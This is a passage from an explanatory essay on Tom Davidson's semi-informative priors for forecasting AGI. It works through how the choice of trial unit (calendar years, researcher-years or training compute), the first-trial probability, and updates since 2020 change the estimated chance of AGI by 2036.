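| Comparison | Reasoning | Implied p per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | A 25% chance within 100 years (conservative) or 50% within 50 years (optimistic) | 1/300 or 1/50 |
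| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | If there are ten, fewer than 0.5 should arrive in a decade | Below 1/100 |
| Past technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Rate at which mathematicians resolve them | About 1/170 |

He considers the first comparison the most informative and the last the least informative, and settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. He describes all four arguments as fairly weak. His 11 examples of ambitious technologies took a median of 75 years, but he picked them from fields that succeeded, and he tries to correct for that with the conservative estimate.

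The first-trial probability, p, is easy to confuse with the final forecast. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the framework, gives Davidson's best guess for p as 4%, but that is his calendar-year forecast for 2036. With a p of 4%, the formula would give 15% for 2036.

### Results for researcher-years and compute

For research effort, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He had no record of how many researcher-years such projects usually take, so he derived p from the calendar version. He chose p so that the researcher-year forecast would equal the calendar forecast if AI research had grown by 4.3% a year, the average growth rate of the number of researchers in the United States between 1930 and 2014.

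AI research had grown faster, at about 11% a year, judging by the number of peer-reviewed papers. At that rate, 1% increases come about 2.5 times as often as at 4.3%. The 64 years of failure therefore count as about 159, and the next 16 as about 40. The formula gives 40/498, or 8%.

For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop one AI system. Davidson would have preferred the total used in all AI research, but that is harder to measure. To set p, he needed to know how many doublings of compute are worth one doubling of cumulative research. In one study, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute, while cumulative research roughly doubled. Davidson used five doublings of compute for each doubling of research.

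He assumed that the largest project in 1956 spent $1 on compute. By 2020, the price of compute had fallen by a factor of 100 billion, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3. Together, these changes amount to almost 59 doublings of the compute used, which count as about 12 doublings of research, or 193 calendar years. If the price fell another 100-fold by 2036 and spending reached $100 million, the 16 years from 2020 would count as about 37, and the chance of AGI in that period would be 7%. If spending reached $100 billion instead, they would count as about 69, and the chance would be 12%.

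Davidson also tried setting p using biological amounts of computation. One version assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time developers train a system with as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. Another assumes a 50% chance by the time they use as much computation as all animal nervous systems performed during evolution, and starts counting only from a level of compute reached shortly before 2020. A third spreads most of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between that starting level and evolution. These versions gave 12%, about 17% and 22%, and averaging them with the research-based estimate gave 15%.

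| One trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the most compute used on one system | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Much of the gap between the central figures for compute and calendar years comes from the biological estimates and late start dates, not from the unit. With the same p of 1/300 and a 1956 start, measuring by compute gives 7% to 12%.

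Davidson gave each unit a weight of one-third. He thought researcher-years and compute use more information about the work going into AI, but that choosing their p takes more speculation, and he judged that these considerations roughly cancelled out in setting the weights. After also giving an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible, he estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

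### The prior after 2021

These forecasts date from the end of 2020, and some of the trials they covered have since passed. Davidson calculated that ruling out AGI by 2025 would lower his probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. If no system meets his definition by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version will have 70 failures and ten years left, which gives a probability of 10/379, or 2.6%.

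Compute has grown much faster than Davidson's cautious scenario assumed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, a level the scenario did not reach until 2036. Under the compute definition, many of the trials Davidson expected by 2036 have therefore already taken place.

A probability of 2.6% would be a poor forecast today. It is lower than the 2020 figure because fewer years remain, but in the six years since then AI systems have gone from struggling with short programming tasks to completing about half of those that take a person a working week. The prior excludes this progress by design. Davidson says such a prior is less useful when forecasters can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. They can now do this at least roughly for AGI, although they still disagree about how far there is to go.

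### Replacing years with units of effort

Davidson defines each research or compute trial as a percentage increase. A simpler approach gives every researcher-year, or every fixed amount of effort, the same chance of success, but its results can look dramatic.

Suppose we choose the unit so that AI researchers had spent 64 units of effort by 2020, matching the 64 calendar years. If cumulative effort grows at a continuous rate of 5% a year, it reaches about 142 units by 2036, an increase of 78. With p still at 1/300, the formula gives 78/441, or 18%, compared with 4.2% for calendar years.

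| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in 2020–2036, calendar years | Chance of AGI in 2020–2036, units of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 32% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 18% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The result depends heavily on the choice of 64 units. With a unit one-tenth the size, researchers would have used 640 units by 2020 and would use another 784 by 2036. If p stayed at 1/300, the chance would be 46%. With a unit ten times the original size, it would be 2.5%. But a smaller unit should also have a smaller chance of success, and cutting p to about 1/3,000 brings the answer back to 18%.

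But adjusting p for the size of the unit doesn't determine what the chance per unit should have been in the first place. Setting both totals to 64 in 2020 gives both versions an 18% chance of AGI by then, but their forecasts differ after that. As of 1956, the calendar version gives even odds of AGI by about 2255, while the effort version gives even odds by about 2051. Anyone who believes the calendar version therefore has no reason to use the same p in the effort version.

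Davidson's conservative estimate was a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years, or by 2056. At 5% growth, cumulative effort would reach 387 units by that date. To give the same chance, p would have to be about 1/1,160 per unit. The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 would then be 6%, not 18%. Most of the original gap came from keeping the same p after changing the unit it applied to.

### Whether a first-trial probability means anything

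Some critics consider p meaningless. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, so it makes little sense to ask how likely the first year of research was to succeed. The chance also changes from trial to trial. No amount of effort would have given ancient Greece an electric light bulb, but by the late nineteenth century several inventors had made working ones. The chance of success was practically zero until people had the necessary materials and knowledge, and then it rose quickly.

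This is a good objection to reading the model literally. Davidson replies that p can instead describe a belief about the total time or effort that AGI will take. When v is 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of success within the first 1/p − 1 trials. If each trial is a year of research, a p of 1/300 means a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years of research. Someone can believe that without thinking that AGI was possible in 1957.

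The shape of the distribution could still be wrong. Davidson tested this with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. He kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at about 25%. Requiring two achievements raised the 2020–2036 forecast from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%. The forecasts rose because the probability removed from the early years moved to later ones.

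However, the forecaster in this test knows only that at least one achievement is missing. Knowing how many are missing can change the forecast far more. Under Laplace's rule, one remaining achievement has a 20% chance of arriving between 2020 and 2036. If three independent ones remain, the chance that all arrive in that period is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The reply therefore supports using p to summarize someone's initial expectations, but it doesn't make the model a good description of how inventors reach a goal.

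### From cost curves to AGI

Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's law in the hindcasts, but this favours counting effort in a prior for AGI only if several further assumptions hold.

A prior on when AGI arrives depends partly on where the threshold for AGI lies. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research makes AI four times as capable on some scale, and AGI requires a level between today's and 100,000 times today's. This gives the rate of progress per doubling but not the location of the threshold. If we consider each factor of ten in that range equally likely to contain the threshold, the first doubling of research has about a 12% chance of reaching AGI. That figure depends on our assumption about the threshold, which cost data can't confirm.

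The curves are also mostly based on production, but AGI depends on research. Even the roughly equal wartime split between experience and outside progress comes from factories making existing designs. Patents are closer to research, but they predicted performance less well than dates did.

Forecasting from an input also requires forecasting the input itself. The hindcasts used actual production, but nobody knows how many AI researchers there will be in 2036. Even the past growth of AI research is uncertain, with estimates in the sources Davidson reviewed ranging from 3% to 21% a year. With his other central assumptions, that range gives a 3.2% to 11% chance of AGI by 2036.

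Even if all these steps held, Wright's law would not support giving each researcher-year an equal chance of producing AGI, because it relates cost to proportional growth in experience. With the solar exponent of 0.38, adding 100 units to a total of 100 lowers cost by 23%, but adding them to a total of 10,000 lowers it by only 0.4%. If AGI follows a similar pattern, a researcher-year today should add much less to the chance of AGI than one in 1960 did.

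Davidson reached his percentage trials by a similar route. He used a standard economic model of research, with much the same form as Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms but with researchers in place of experimental compute:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders further progress. In many fields, the number of researchers has grown exponentially without progress speeding up, which implies that φ is below 1. Technology then follows an experience curve, as algorithms can in their model:

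A ∝ R^(1/(1−φ))

R is cumulative researcher-years. If φ is 0.5, doubling R quadruples A. Davidson also assumed that every 1% increase in A has the same chance of producing AGI, which implies that 1% increases in R also have equal chances. If φ were exactly 1, each researcher-year would have an equal chance instead, but he found no evidence that it is.

Equal chances per researcher-year also lead to strange forecasts. If effort keeps growing at 5% a year, the chance of AGI in any one year rises towards 4.9% and stays there, even after 1,000 years of failure. With percentage trials, the yearly chance gradually falls.

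If cumulative effort grows by the same percentage every year, each year contains the same number of 1% increases. Assigning an equal chance of AGI to each 1% increase is then equivalent to assigning an equal chance to each year. Moore's law and Wright's law usually forecast about equally well for the same reason. In the worked example, assigning equal chances to percentage increases instead of units of effort brings the forecast from 18% back to 4.2%. Counting effort in percentage increases changes the forecast only if effort grows faster or slower than the forecaster assumed when setting p.

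### Arguments for each unit

The best argument for calendar years is that the evidence for p comes in years. Historians can usually say how long it took to achieve powered flight or prove a conjecture, but seldom how many researcher-years went into it. Those durations already reflect the usual growth in effort and help from other fields. Adding people also can't speed up some work, because one result has to come before the next. Davidson acknowledges that his researcher-year trials ignore the benefit of spreading research over time.

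Supporters of researcher-years can reply that even Davidson's calendar version counts only years in which someone is working on the problem. It also gives 1957, when perhaps ten people were working on AI, the same weight as 2019, when more than 22,000 researchers published in the field. If a field grows much faster than the historical fields it is compared with, it's reasonable to expect it to reach its goal in fewer years.

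Compute has the most direct evidence behind it, since AI models with similar algorithms perform better when developers train them with more compute. It has also grown at very uneven rates, and a forecast that ignores those changes could be badly wrong. But converting compute into chances of AGI takes a lot of guesswork. If spending reached $100 billion by 2036, Davidson's research-based method would give a 13% chance of AGI, assuming five doublings of compute are worth one doubling of research. The chance would be 22% if one doubling of compute were enough, and 8% if it took ten.

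### Mixing units and allowing for uncertain effort

Since none of these arguments is decisive, a forecaster can give some weight to each unit and should adjust the weights as evidence comes in. With a p of 1/300 per calendar year, AGI had an 18% chance of arriving by 2020 under the calendar version and a 35% chance under the researcher-year version. AGI did not arrive, which is stronger evidence against the researcher-year version. If the two weights started equal, they become 56% for calendar years and 44% for researcher-years, and the combined forecast for 2036 is 5.9%.

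Leaving the weights fixed would be inconsistent, as Davidson illustrates with a button. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound and a 50% chance that each press has a 50% chance of making one. The first press then has a 25% chance of making a sound. If you kept using 25% after each silent press, you would put the chance of a sound within three presses at 58%, despite believing there was a 50% chance that the button never makes one.

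A mixture assumes that only one of the units is right. Researchers and compute probably both matter, and each may be more useful when the other is plentiful. Davidson suggests defining a trial as a 1% increase in a combined measure, such as L^α C^(1−α), where L is labour, C is compute and α is the importance of labour. This would match how AI companies work more closely than a mixture does, but the forecaster would have to estimate α as well as p.

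A forecast needs a separate range for future effort. The table uses the earlier example, in which effort grew by 5% a year until 2020 and p is 1/300, with different paths for effort after 2020.

| Growth in yearly effort after 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036, equal chance per unit | Chance of AGI by 2036, equal chance per percentage increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 18% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 26% | 5.7% |
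| 20% | 51% | 9.6% |

Forecasters should average the probabilities in such a table, not the amounts of effort. If no growth and 20% growth are equally likely, the average probability with an equal chance per unit is 32%. Putting the average amount of effort into the formula would give 37%, which is too high because each extra unit adds less to the probability than the one before.

Effort also depends on progress. Davidson thought companies would spend $100 billion on a single system only if earlier ones had shown promising and profitable results. So a forecast of very high spending already assumes that AI will do well, and a low forecast may assume that it will disappoint. Someone who then adjusts the prior for how well AI systems are performing could easily count the same good results twice.
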